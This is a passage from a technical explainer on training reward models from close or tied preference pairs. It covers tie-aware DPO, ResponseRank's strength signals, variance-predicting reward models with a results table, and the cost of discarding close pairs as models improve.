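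The tie-aware loss had its largest advantage over ordinary DPO when the training data consisted entirely of these ties. That advantage was easy to achieve, because ordinary DPO was learning from labels that should have been close to arbitrary, while the tie-aware loss left the model mostly unchanged.

Whether a tie-aware loss is appropriate also depends on why the annotator called a tie. For two equally good dinner suggestions, a score gap of zero is correct. If hurried annotators call the two paracetamol answers a tie, the same loss trains the model to treat a safe dose and a dangerous one as equally good. Discarding that pair would do less harm, and checking the dose would give a clear preference.

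### Inferring preference strength

In some close pairs, people have a weak preference rather than none. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to give such pairs smaller score gaps. They rank several pairs by how strong the preferences seem to be, then train the model to put the score gaps in the same order and to score the preferred response higher in every pair.

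The simplest case has one pair with a strong preference and one with a weak preference. If s₁ and s₂ are their score gaps, always measured as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

When both gaps are zero, this pushes the strong pair's scores apart with a force of 0.67 and the weak pair's with a force of 0.17, compared with 0.5 for both under the standard loss. The difference shrinks as the strong pair's gap grows, so the method delays the push on a weak preference more than it limits that push. With only one pair in the ranking, the method is identical to the standard loss.

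The developer still needs a way to tell which preferences are strong. Kaufmann and colleagues tried three signals on MultiPref, training 30 models with each.

- Response time did not help. People often choose faster when they have a stronger preference, and the researchers compared times only within each annotator because some people read faster than others. But MultiPref's annotators also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which probably obscured the time they spent deciding.
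- The strength that annotators stated, slight or clear, raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- Agreement among the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 points. With this signal, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match standard training.

A control experiment suggests that part of the benefit comes from the loss function rather than the strength information. When the researchers ranked pairs at random, accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs was still higher than that of the standard model trained for the same number of passes through the data. On RewardBench 2, accuracy improved only when the ranking used informative signals.

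The saving of 30% is also smaller than it sounds, because measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair. A developer with a fixed budget could instead collect single judgements on four times as many pairs, and Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which approach would produce the better reward model. If a dataset already has several annotators per pair, as MultiPref does, using their agreement requires no more judgements. However, the method discards ties, so it helps with pairs on which people have a weak preference but not with those on which they have none.

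### Predicting a distribution of scores

When each response gets a single score, a gap of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* proposes reward models that can distinguish these cases. One version predicts an average score and a variance for each response. The difference between two responses' scores then has a distribution, which the researchers divide into ranges for the answers an annotator could give. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted share of each answer matches the share of annotators who gave it.

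For the two dinner suggestions, the model should predict similar averages and small variances. For "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", it should predict similar averages and large variances, because half of the annotators strongly prefer each answer.

Another version, for HelpSteer2, predicts how likely annotators are to give a response each rating from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5 are both high.

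The researchers tested whether each model could tell significantly diverging pairs from pairs whose annotators agreed on a winner. The last column below gives the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair with an agreed winner, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | Dataset | Accuracy on annotators' choices | Detecting diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
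| Single score, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| Average and variance | MultiPref | 66.4% | 0.62 |
| Single score, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Average and variance | HelpSteer2 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | HelpSteer2 | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting a variance did not reduce accuracy, and it helped somewhat to detect disagreement. But a score of 0.65 is far from reliable, so a developer who removed every pair the model flagged would also lose many on which people agree. The test compared diverging pairs with agreed ones, so it doesn't show that these models can identify ties.

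These models learned about disagreement from individual annotators' answers. A model that outputs a distribution but trains only on one winner per pair has much less to learn from. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one such model, which predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 9. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response gets a higher score than the rejected one.

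That loss pushes the chosen response's scores up and the rejected one's down, so a forced label on a close pair still drives their scores apart. Giving both responses the same score distribution doesn't minimize the loss. If each were equally likely to get any score from 1 to 9, the chosen one would score higher only 44% of the time, because ties don't count as wins.

Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the method may produce a better reward model overall. The researchers also argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but their main experiments don't test whether the predicted spread is wider on pairs they disagree on.

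### What discarding costs as models improve

If both responses to a prompt are usually good, more pairs will be close, and a developer who discards close pairs will need more judgements for each usable pair. On average, each usable pair takes 1.25 judgements when 20% of pairs are close, 2.5 when 60% are close, and 5 when 80% are close.

The remaining pairs will also be less typical of the model's work. Most will come from prompts on which one response was clearly poor, so the model will keep learning to avoid obvious failures but learn little about choosing between two good answers. On ordinary prompts, where both answers are good, its preferences may then be as arbitrary and confident as those of Chen and colleagues' models on held-out ties.

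Losing the pairs with hidden errors is more serious. As obvious mistakes become rarer, a larger share of those that remain will be ones annotators overlook, like the word "eighteen". Annotators will call those pairs ties, and the developer will discard them along with the pairs that really are equal.

A developer can estimate this loss by having someone check a random sample of the discarded pairs against reliable sources. If 10 out of 200 contain an error that should have decided the label, then 60,000 discarded pairs probably include between 1,600 and 5,400 with such an error. The pairs that the checker corrects can go back into the training data as clear pairs. The pairs that really are equal can form a test set for the finished model, which should give both responses in each pair nearly the same score.

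The Qwen2 team sampled many responses and kept the best and worst, which is another way to keep finding clear pairs as the model improves. But this relies on the reward model to rank the responses. If its scores don't reflect a wrong dose, the dangerous answer may get the highest score because it has a friendlier ending.
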